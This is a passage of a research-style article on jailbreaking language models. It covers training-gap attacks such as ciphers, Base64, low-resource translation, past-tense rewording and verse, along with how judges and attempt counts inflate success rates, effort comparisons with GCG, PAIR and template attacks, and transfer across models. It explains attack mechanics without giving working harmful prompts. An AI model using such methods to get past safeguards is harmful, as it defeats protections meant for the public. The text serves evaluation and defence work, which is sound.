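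Very strange inputs can also trigger refusals by their appearance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.44% of the harmless requests that Broomfield and colleagues put into unusual picture formats. They suggest that ciphers may be more common in safety training than in pretraining, which would also explain why Llama 3.1 refused nearly everything written in disguised letters. For such forms, refusal depends on how close the input is to the examples that taught the model to refuse, rather than on how far it is from ordinary prose. A well-known cipher may be closer to those examples than a polite question about the past is.

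Outsiders usually cannot measure that distance, but they can measure consistency. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that testers report, alongside the usual score, how consistently a model behaves across requests with the same meaning and how much better novel attacks do than familiar ones. For encoded requests, testers would also need harmless controls. Llama 3.1 refused harmful requests very consistently in both plain and disguised letters, and only the harmless requests revealed that it had stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless when the letters were disguised.

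## What counts as success, and are the answers any use?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported success rates of 88%, 65% and 73% for the past-tense attack on GPT-4o. All three figures come from the same experiment and differ only in which judge scored the replies. The number of attempts, the test requests chosen and the way garbled replies are counted can change a rate just as much, so rates from different studies are rarely directly comparable.

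### The judge

The 88% comes from using GPT-4 as the judge, and the 65% from using Llama 3 70B. The 73% comes from a rule-based judge, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. That judge also counted 13% of GPT-4o's replies to the plain requests as successes, while the other two counted 1%. For GPT-4o mini's replies to the plain requests, it counted 34%, presumably because the model often refused in words that were not on the list. Which model looks weakest also depends on the judge. With GPT-4 it is R2D2, at 98%, but with Llama 3 it is GPT-4o mini, at 66%, and R2D2 scores 56%.

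Judges can disagree far more about translated requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One attack translated the requests into the four low-resource languages used in the 2023 GPT-4 study. The table compares its results with those of two other attacks, averaged over the three models.

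| Judge | Low-resource languages | Science-fiction story template | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (no refusal phrase) | 96.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 62.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 30B with written scoring instructions | 2.7% | 37.3% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help with the request. The classifier passed 40 of the 50, so it apparently counted at least 21 bare translations as successes.

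The classifier gave the story template zero and Qwen3 gave it 37.3%, so the judges differ in more than strictness. Without independent human labels, Nguyen and colleagues could not establish which judge was right about the remaining replies. The 2.7% doesn't show that the models were safe, because they may have understood little of these languages. They are small, and two date from 2023.

### The number of attempts

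A single past-tense rewording succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o, and up to 20 rewordings succeeded on 88%. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.57 and K = 20, this comes to 0.99999995, so all 100 requests should have succeeded, but 12 did not. The chance of success must therefore vary between requests. As an invented example, suppose 60 of the requests have a 90% chance per attempt, 32 have a 10% chance and 8 have no chance. The expected success rate is then 57% after one attempt and 88% after 20, as in the experiment.

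Other mixtures would also fit the two figures, but the results by subject suggest concentration too. For most models, the attack succeeded on nearly all requests about hacking, economic harm, fraud and government decisions, and on fewer about harassment, disinformation and sexual content.

Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, then 20 harmless replies to a request will produce at least one false success 18% of the time.

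Sending a plain request many times can succeed without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, with ordinary randomness in the replies. With one reply per request, none of the three judges counted any successes. With 100, the rule-based judge counted at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of them and Qwen3 for 50%. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

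A study that sends each plain request once and each disguised request 20 times will therefore exaggerate the effect of the disguise.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the story template by 64% to 32% when it could produce up to 25 replies and the template only one. When each could produce at most five, the template did better, by 66% to 16%. The second test also gave the rewriting attack one starting point instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

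Some studies report an average instead of the best result. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) samples ten replies to each prompt and scores each from 0 to 1. It calls the mean score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt that produces nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. The mean describes a typical reply, but the maximum matters more to an attacker who can keep asking.

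### Test requests and unclear replies

The past-tense attack on GPT-4o reached a 100% success rate when Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 50 requests from AdvBench and 100 attempts. Both the requests and the number of attempts differed from the main experiment, so it is hard to tell which change raised the rate. Since success varies by subject, a test with more requests about hacking and fewer about harassment would probably give a higher rate even with the same number of attempts.

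*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found several defects in popular test sets. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so a single weakness counts many times. Other sets include questions nobody could answer, such as a request for a diagnosis with no symptoms given. Some include questions that GPT-4 answers without any attack, which inflates every attack's success rate. The researchers built their own set of 313 requests that major models refused when asked directly and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

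Success rates measured on small test sets are also imprecise. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 requests and 14 with 50.

A study must also decide how to count replies that are neither refusals nor answers, which Wei and colleagues labelled "unclear". One of their attacks used ROT13, a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Under this attack, GPT-4 answered 16% of requests, refused 22% and gave unclear replies to 62%. The success rate is 16% if unclear replies count as failures, 42% if the study excludes them and 78% if they count as successes.

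The 42% is the best measure of whether refusal carried over to ROT13, but it is based on only about 12 replies. Claude v1.3 gave unclear replies to 91% of the ROT13 requests, so its 3% success rate is almost no evidence about its safety training.

### Scoring the quality of an answer

An on-topic answer may still be vague or wrong. Wei and colleagues thought that the answers they obtained often looked informative and accurate, but they did not score this. StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues developed, does score quality. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

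score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply with ratings of 4 and 3 gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal gets zero, and so does a rambling reply with the lowest rating on both scales.

Five people rated 1,361 replies to test the StrongREJECT judge. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the judge's average score was 0.012 above theirs, while the average from checking for refusal phrases was 0.484 above. The phrase check was also bad at ranking jailbreaks. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to put the less effective attacks first. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.85.

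Souly and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that the 2023 study reported for GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic. The earlier paper printed the start of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions. The full replies in the new attempt were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained no usable information on explosives.

Most of the 37 jailbreaks in a larger test scored poorly too. But choosing the best jailbreak for each request gave an average score of at least 0.95 on all three models, including GPT-4o, so weak results for individual attacks don't mean a model is safe.

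StrongREJECT doesn't check facts, however. A detailed, confident answer can score well even if it is wrong.

### How much accuracy jailbreaks cost

Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, which most harmful requests don't have. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, therefore made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions, either by instruction or by training, and then jailbroke them. They define the jailbreak tax as

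tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

If a model gets 90% of questions right normally and 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answers, so the tax mostly reflects the chance that an answer is correct, which is the third factor in the earlier formula.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely between attacks. Instructions that directly cancelled the order to refuse did not reduce accuracy, which shows that the models had kept their abilities. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced accuracy on school maths problems by up to 92%. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters did not reduce the tax for most attacks.

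The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training by rewording maths problems to be about crimes. Some attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, from researchers at Anthropic, revises the finding about larger models. They applied their 28 jailbreaks to harmless science questions from five benchmarks. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. About two thirds of Opus's drop came from one benchmark of multi-step DNA-cloning problems, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On each of the other four, its accuracy fell by about 5 points or less.

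The two studies don't measure quite the same thing. The Anthropic researchers counted every question, including those a model failed to decode, and most of their jailbreaks were ciphers. A stronger model can decode more of them, so some of the improvement comes from understanding the questions rather than answering them. But losses from the other jailbreaks also fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up, so better decoding can't fully explain the improvement. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best result, so a less careful attacker might see larger losses than they estimated.

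### Do stranger forms cost more?

Across all models and jailbreaks, the Anthropic researchers found no significant correlation (−0.25, p = 0.21) between lost accuracy and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The length that a jailbreak added to the prompt predicted the loss much better, with a correlation of 0.69. Ciphers do often worsen the answers of weaker models, which can't decode the harder ones.

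Perplexity is an imperfect measure of strangeness, though. A code that replaces each letter with a string of exotic symbols looks very odd to a person, but it can be fairly predictable to a model because the strings repeat. The result is good evidence that high perplexity alone doesn't explain the loss, but some other difference from ordinary prose still might.

Nikolić and colleagues tested several attacks, including translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. On the hardest maths problems, the translation attack cut accuracy by more than 40%, while PAIR, which produces fluent prose, cut it by more than 80%. Rewriting may have lost or distorted part of the problem.

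The past tense can also make an answer less useful without making the request hard to read. Andriushchenko and Flammarion counted successes on 84% of requests to OpenAI's o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview, but noticed that many answers gave an attacker less than the original request had asked for. For example, a model asked about a certain kind of article might explain in general terms how people write them instead of writing one. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were accurate.

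The kind of task may matter more than the form. In the Anthropic study, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. The researchers call this pattern suggestive because they used only five benchmarks, and Nikolić and colleagues found no similar increase as maths problems got harder. In a preliminary test on longer research tasks with tools, nine jailbreaks cut the score of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. In the cipher conditions, the model was supposed to keep working in cipher but often switched to plain text, so the loss could be different for an attacker who needed to hide the whole task.

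### What to check in a reported rate

Before trusting a success rate, a reader should look for:

- what counted as a success, and what happened to unclear replies;
- a comparison of the judge with human ratings, in the languages and formats of the test (StrongREJECT's own validation does not automatically apply when a different model does the scoring, as Nguyen and colleagues point out);
- the number of attempts per request, and whether the attack used the same judge to choose its best attempt;
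- results for the plain requests with the same judge and the same number of attempts;
- results for harmless requests in the same form, with a check that the answers are correct;
- the number of requests, their subjects and any near-duplicates;
- the exact model version, system prompt and sampling settings.

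## How do these attacks compare with templates and automated search in effort?

Attacks with the same success rate can take very different amounts of work. A template attack needs a prewritten text. An automated search needs many queries to the target model, and usually either a second language model to write the attempts or access to the target's weights. A training-gap attack needs a suitable form and a way to convert requests into it, such as a translation service. Xu and colleagues argue that training-gap attacks take the least effort of the three.

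### How templates and searches work

A harmless template might be "You are a baker on a cookery show. Explain to the audience how to ___." The same text works for making bread or pancakes, and the user doesn't need to know anything about the model.

Searches need more because they use each attempt to improve the next. The best-known methods differ mainly in what they learn from an attempt.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a string of tokens to the end of a request and adjusts the string until the model is likely to begin its reply in a compliant way. For a pancake recipe, the desired opening t might be "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". The search looks for a suffix s that makes this loss as small as possible:

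L(s) = −log P(t | request, s)

The gradient of the loss can be used to estimate which token substitutions would reduce the loss. The estimate is rough because one token cannot turn into another by small steps. The algorithm therefore tests a batch of promising substitutions on the model, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

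The search minimizes a loss, but a low loss doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. Xu and colleagues tracked the loss during an attack on a randomly chosen request. Against Vicuna, an early open chat model, the attack had succeeded five times after 12 steps. Against Llama 2, the loss ended lower than it did against Vicuna, but the attack still hadn't succeeded after 75 steps. The comparison covers only one request.

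PAIR doesn't require access to the target model's weights. An attacking language model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacking model then uses the score and the reply to revise the prompt. The resulting prompt is ordinary prose, usually tailored to one request. Each round requires calls to several models. A variant called TAP pursues several branches of revision at once.

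GPTFuzz takes its name from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs. It starts from a collection of human-written templates. A language model alters one of them, the algorithm tries the new version on the target, and versions that work join the collection. The algorithm uses past results to choose which template to alter next. Because GPTFuzz both starts from templates and produces them, template attacks and automated search overlap.

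### A ranking on five dimensions

Xu and colleagues compare the three categories on five dimensions. Specificity here means how closely an attack is tailored to one particular model.

| Dimension | Search-based | Template | Training-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | highest | lowest | middle |
| Specificity | lowest | middle | highest |
| Ease of use | hardest | easiest | middle |
| Ease of fix | hardest | easy | comparatively easy |
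| Running cost | highest | middle | lowest |

Automated search ranks as complex and expensive because it uses algorithms and many repetitions. Templates are easy to use because they come ready-made, but their long texts use more tokens. Training-gap attacks, on this account, require substantial insight into how the model works, and they are specific to a model because each model has its own safety training. The next section tests the claim about specificity, and a later one tests the claim that these gaps are easy to fix.

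Xu and colleagues say the five dimensions come from their analysis and experiments. But they tested only five search-based and four template attacks, so the training-gap column is based on argument. The template set they took from *Jailbroken* did include some encodings, but they list the five most successful prompt types from that set for each model, and none is an encoding used alone.

Some training-gap attacks plausibly take little compute to run. Base64 makes a question only a third longer, whereas a role-play template can add several hundred words. But text in languages that models split into many small tokens takes more compute to process. The cipher prompts that Yuan and colleagues used on GPT-4 were also long, because of the text around the request.

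It is less clear that these attacks require insight into a particular model. Yong and colleagues used machine translation and had no access to GPT-4's internals. They needed the general idea that refusal might not carry over to languages with little training data, which would have applied to almost any chat model of the time.

### The experiment

Xu and colleagues ran their nine attacks on Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 60 harmful requests, ten in each of six categories, repeated each query five times, and limited most searches to 75 steps per request. They gave GCG 500 steps on Llama 2 because a trial with 18 requests had suggested that it would mostly fail with fewer. A classifier with 92% accuracy labelled the replies. The results are historical, since these models are far behind those of late 2026.

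The table shows five of the nine attacks. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked. The second is efficiency, the paper's term for the share of individual queries that worked.

| Attack | Family | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "78 templates" collection | template | 100% / 21.6% | 100% / 57.0% | 83% / 3.3% |
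| Prompts from *Jailbroken* | template | 100% / 17.9% | 100% / 23.4% | 100% / 10.8% |
| GPTFuzz | search | 100% / 18.7% | 100% / 50.2% | 43% / 1.7% |
| PAIR | search | 80% / 6.9% | 95% / 14.8% | 73% / 2.8% |
| GCG | search | needs weights | 55% / 14.1% | 28% / 0.44% |

The paper reports GCG's efficiency on Llama 2 as 0.04%, but its count of 54 successes in 12,262 queries gives 0.44%, or one success in about 227 queries, compared with one in 30 for the template collection. The paper also reports that GCG needed 204 steps on average to jailbreak a request on Llama 2. That average seems to include the 43 requests on which GCG failed, because 12,262 queries divided by all 60 requests is about 204.

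Xu and colleagues conclude that templates were especially effective and that attacks using a model's internals did worse than attacks that don't. Both conclusions hold for this experiment, with exceptions. One exception is DeepInception, a template that wraps the request in nested stories, which succeeded on at most 6 of the 60 requests on any model.

The success rates also come from unequal numbers of attempts. The template collection used 385 per request, while PAIR averaged 72 on Llama 2. The two did about equally well per query on that model, so some of the collection's lead, 83% to 73%, may come from its extra attempts.

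Query counts don't support the ranking on the effort of running the attacks, either. The four template attacks accounted for 69,300 of the 79,314 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, or 87%. GPTFuzz and the template collection both succeeded on all 60 requests, but GPTFuzz used 1,629 queries and the collection 23,100. These counts overstate the effort templates need, because the researchers sent every template for every request, and an attacker could stop at the first that worked. The counts also leave out calls to the model that writes the attempts and, for GCG, the gradient computation, so they understate the effort of automated search. The experiment didn't measure total effort, so it can't show which family takes less.

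The effort an automated search takes depends heavily on the target model. GPTFuzz needed only 647 queries on Vicuna. On Llama 2 it used all 4,500 queries it was allowed, 75 for each of 60 requests, and succeeded on 26 of the requests. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 2's more thorough safety training.

Small details of the set-up also affected the results. When Xu and colleagues left out the marker that closes the user's turn in Llama 2's chat format, the template collection succeeded on all 60 requests instead of 50, and its efficiency rose from 3.3% to 13.9%. Some role-play templates did worse without the marker, and the researchers could not explain why.

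### Discovery and reuse

"Effort" covers two different activities. Discovery means finding an attack that works on a model, and reuse means applying it to further requests. If discovery costs D and each use costs r, then the cost for N requests is

C(N) = D + rN

A search that starts afresh for each request takes sN queries in total, where s is the number of queries per request and N is the number of requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a search takes 200 queries per request, while finding a reusable prompt takes 5,000 queries and each use takes 2. The totals are equal at about 25 requests, and beyond that the reusable prompt takes fewer queries.

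The ranking by Xu and colleagues mixes the effort of discovering an attack with the effort of reusing it. Search takes a lot of resources to run, mostly for discovery, whereas the resources needed to run a template go toward reuse. Training-gap attacks get their complexity score for the insight needed to discover them and their cost score for the tokens needed to reuse them. It makes more sense to compare the families on discovery and reuse separately.

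People find templates by trial and error. Once someone posts a template online, others can reuse it with almost no effort by pasting a request into a slot. That ease may not last. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect exact copies of public prompts to become less effective because developers patch widely shared ones. They expect the underlying mechanism to carry over, but only in newly written prompts, so later users would have to repeat part of the discovery. Developers also test models against old attacks. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

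Search methods differ in how often the search must be repeated. PAIR searches again for each new request, and so does GCG in the form that Xu and colleagues ran, which finds a separate suffix for every request. GPTFuzz produces a template that can be reused for many requests, and GCG can also produce a single suffix meant to work on many requests. A user who already has such a template or suffix can use it like any other ready-made text.

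In 2023 and 2024, training-gap attacks could take little effort to find and to use. Zulu translations worked on GPT-4 about half the time, so an attacker would have found that weakness within the first few tries. The past-tense attack usually worked on GPT-4o with a single rewording. Even when more rewordings were allowed, the attack wasn't a search, because later rewordings didn't use the results of earlier ones.

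These are the ideas that worked, though. Researchers seldom publish the forms they tried without success, so nobody knows how much effort it takes on average to discover a training gap. Reusing a form that works can also take effort, since the user may have to translate or decode the reply.

A gap can also become less useful, as a template can. Translating requests now helps attackers little on OpenAI's newer models, so they have to find something new.

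### Expert time on recent systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests safeguards in partnership with developers, reported figures on this effort for two leading systems in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, that got the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. The expert needed more than 7 hours to do the same for the second system, which was released six months later.

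The forty-fold increase arose partly because the expert could find and apply an already public weakness on the earlier system, while the later one required a new attack. The 10 minutes don't include the time originally spent discovering that weakness, and AISI doesn't report how long a new attack on the earlier system would have taken. The comparison is therefore good evidence that reusing a public weakness no longer worked, but weaker evidence that finding a new attack had become forty times harder.

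The times are also for attacks on whole systems, so it's unclear how much of the effort went into overcoming the model's own refusals. AISI attributes the progress to safety training, separate programs that monitor conversations, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It expects that a beginner would need far longer.

Even so, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the effort varied widely. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* puts the time to jailbreak one model for biological misuse at about 5 hours, and AISI reports that jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request are often much easier to find. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Anyone can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring.

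Across the systems in a public attack competition, AISI found almost no correlation between general ability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It adds that a more capable system can be easier to attack when it understands a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not. This resembles mismatched generalization, except that the gap is between two models rather than between two stages of one model's training.

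### The price of a known technique

Timm and colleagues estimated the cost in dollars. They collected 67 known techniques, including role-play frames, fake authority, translation and encodings such as Base64. In June and July 2026, they tested 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, out of more than 100 million possible ones. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subjects, which included chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

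| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

One experienced tester put together the 500 combinations in the middle column. For Grok, 77% of them were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, 46% were, compared with 1.8%. The tester chose them using earlier experience of what tends to work. The dollar figures cover only the random search, so they don't include the earlier work behind those choices.

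The counts are probably too low. The automated judge missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human labels marked as successful. If it missed them at that rate throughout, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold. Finding a universal jailbreak on Grok or Gemini may therefore take less effort than the table shows.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000 for the two models that resisted its attacks. This figure is a statistical lower limit, so an attacker who spent that much might not find one. Universal jailbreaks may nevertheless exist for these models. With no successes in 1,000 random draws, a 95% Wilson interval (a standard margin of error for proportions) allows a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, which could mean several hundred thousand successful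 combinations in a space of 100 million.

These prices apply only to fixed prompts that combine techniques, so they don't show what an encoding or a translation would achieve alone. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise a prompt in response to the target's replies, because running them for every request would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where the success of fixed prompts levels off.

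*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) did run searches of that kind. It tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Searches that adapt to the model's replies accounted for most of the remaining successes, while the study describes fixed disguises of the request as "near-fully neutralised". If those disguises include encodings, as the term suggests, then reusing a well-known encoding gains an attacker very little on these two models, and the attacker has to put effort into search. Both models come from one developer, though, and a low-effort combination of known techniques may still be enough on Grok or Gemini.

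Attackers and defenders now use computers for much of the searching that people used to do. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Hours of expert time therefore account for a shrinking share of the effort needed to find a jailbreak.

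Even when a successful attack takes a lot of effort, the model itself may still have a gap. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra 91.5%. Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Sol, in cyber or any other subject. OpenAI's set may contain stronger attacks than the ones Timm and colleagues tried, or the filters around Sol may have blocked what the model would have answered. If the filters explain the result, the attacker's extra effort goes into getting past them, and the gap in the model's refusals remains.

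## Are training-gap attacks specific to one model?

Training-gap attacks often work on models from several developers, but their success rates vary widely. The way gaps arise suggests that each attack should be specific to one model. A gap consists of inputs that a model understands but does not reliably refuse. A model's understanding depends on its size and pretraining, while its refusals depend on the examples its developer chose. Developers make these choices separately, so two models need not have the same gaps.

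Training-gap attacks may also work across models, because developers pretrain on much of the same public text and most of the available refusal data consists of plain requests in English. A form of request that is missing from one developer's examples is therefore probably missing from another's. To settle the question, researchers have to measure transfer, or how well an attack made for one model works on another.

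### Specific in design or in reach

An attack is specific in design if creating it requires knowledge of a particular model, and specific in reach if it works on only that model. Xu and colleagues rank training-gap attacks first for specificity. Their ranking relies on both ideas, but an attack can be specific in one sense but not the other.

GCG suffixes are designed for a specific model, because the search that finds them uses the model's weights, but some also work on other models. Role-play templates are not designed for a specific model, since people write them without access to any model's internals. But if one developer trains its model to refuse a template, the template works only on other developers' models. Zulu translations were not designed specifically for GPT-4 either, and finding out whether they work on other models requires testing them there.

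### Thirty methods and three models

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues compared how well 30 methods worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The methods included plain requests as a baseline, techniques based on competing objectives or mismatched generalization, combinations of these techniques, and popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website.

The main test used 32 harmful requests. The researchers took half from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, using every example in it, and adapted the other half from Anthropic's attempts to provoke harmful answers. Developers had used such requests to guide safety training, so the models should have been well prepared for them. The researchers labelled every reply by hand.

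The researchers also tested whether the three best attacks would work on requests they had not seen when designing them. GPT-4 generated 500 new requests. Removing near-duplicates left 338, and removing those that GPT-4 or Claude answered without any attack left 317. The researchers ran this test only on GPT-4 and Claude.

The table shows the share of the 32 main requests that each model answered.

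| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Role-play template | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | 38% | 0% | 3% |
| Best combination of techniques | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The role-play template's results varied most between models. On the 317 further requests, it succeeded 86% of the time with GPT-4 and never with Claude. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. They write that all the role-play attacks scored zero on Claude, but their table gives one of them 9%, or three requests. Claude also failed to answer a harmless question about unicorns when it was placed in two of the four role-play prompts, including the one tested on the 317 requests. It seems to have learned to refuse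 those two prompts regardless of the request inside them.

Base64, by contrast, worked about equally well on the leading models of two competing developers. So in this experiment, a template was more model-specific than Base64, the textbook training-gap attack.

But the encyclopedia attack, which Wei and colleagues also attribute to mismatched generalization, worked on GPT-4, while Claude refused all 32 of these requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 97% of them. Both of those models had therefore learned refusals that covered this form of request. A training-gap attack can work on many models or only a few, depending on its form.

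### Why Base64 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo

GPT-3.5 Turbo's result is 3% for both Base64 and encyclopedia articles, but for different reasons. The labels allow a rough estimate of the first two factors in the three-factor formula, which are how often a model understands a request and how often it answers one it understands. If an unclear reply means the model did not understand, the estimates for Base64 are as follows.

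| Model | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, leaving out unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% | 33% |

On this reading, GPT-4 understood all the requests, Claude 94% and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 9%. Each model answered a similar share of the requests it understood. The attack would then appear specific to the two stronger models only because GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not follow it, and all three might have had the same weakness in their refusals.

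However, the 33% is very weak evidence. It comes from one answer and two refusals, which give a 95% Wilson interval of about 6% to 79%.

An "unclear" reply also doesn't always mean that the model failed to understand the request. The label covers every reply that is neither a refusal nor both harmful and on topic. In one such reply, Claude rejected the question's premise in well-formed Base64, so it had clearly understood. The main Base64 test also told the models to reply in Base64, which a model might be able to read but not write. When Wei and colleagues put the requests in plain English and asked only for the replies to be in Base64, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were still unclear, so much of its trouble may have been with writing Base64.

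Another version encoded only the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 53% of the requests and gave unclear replies to the rest. It could not answer the harmless question about unicorns in this form, so it may have refused because encoded text looked suspicious or because it understood enough of the request. GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests, and Claude answered none. The demand for an encoded reply must have contributed a good deal to the 34% and 38%, so those figures overstate how much the encoded request alone weakened refusal.

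The harmless question is also a weak test of understanding, because there was only one. In the main Base64 test, Claude answered that question incorrectly but gave on-topic answers to 12 harmful requests. A better test would use many harmless questions and ask for replies in ordinary text.

### The past tense and borrowed suffixes

The past-tense attack also works on several independently trained models, which is why Andriushchenko and Flammarion call it transferable. They did not tailor the rewordings to any target model. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the attack succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

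They compared this with GCG suffixes that an automated search had found using Vicuna, one for each request. According to the same judge, these suffixes also succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Only the training-gap attack transferred to the newer model, the reverse of what the ranking by Xu and colleagues predicts.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to search-based attacks. GCG suffixes had been public for about a year, while the past-tense attack was new. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take the drop to 1% as a sign that developers had patched a known attack. New suffixes might have transferred better to GPT-4o, and the past tense might do worse on models trained since then. An attack can work on fewer models once developers respond to it, so a comparison between families should use attacks that are about equally well known.

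In the earlier results, the past-tense attack's success also varied widely between models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that OpenAI aligned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in the same way, because the attack worked about equally well on both. But the future tense worked much better on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini, so the two models differed more than the past-tense results suggest.

Suffixes had never transferred reliably, even before developers had much time to respond. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. Vulnerability depended heavily on the method of safety training. Models trained with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies, were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the search for suffixes ran directly on them. Models aligned by fine-tuning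 on example replies refused many plain requests, but the suffixes jailbroke them easily.

An attack described as "universal" may work on many requests without working on many models. Most of the suffixes that Meade and colleagues found using the fine-tuned models also worked on new requests from five different domains. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transfer, reports that transfer between requests depends strongly on the model. On Mistral 7B, suffixes from a search of only ten steps worked on other requests 30% of the time. The paper attributes such wide transfer between requests to insufficient safety training, not to any basic property of how these models represent text. Transfer between models may have other causes.

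### Requests in verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison of developers in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They had the language model DeepSeek R1 rewrite each of 1,200 harmful requests from a standard MLCommons test set as a poem. They then sent each original and each poem once to each of 25 models from nine providers. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply was unsafe, and human reviewers checked a sample.

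Nobody adapted the poems to any target, so the attack was not designed for a specific model. It worked on many models, but much more often on some than on others. The table gives the share of unsafe replies for each provider's models.

| Provider | Plain requests | Requests in verse |
|---|---|---|
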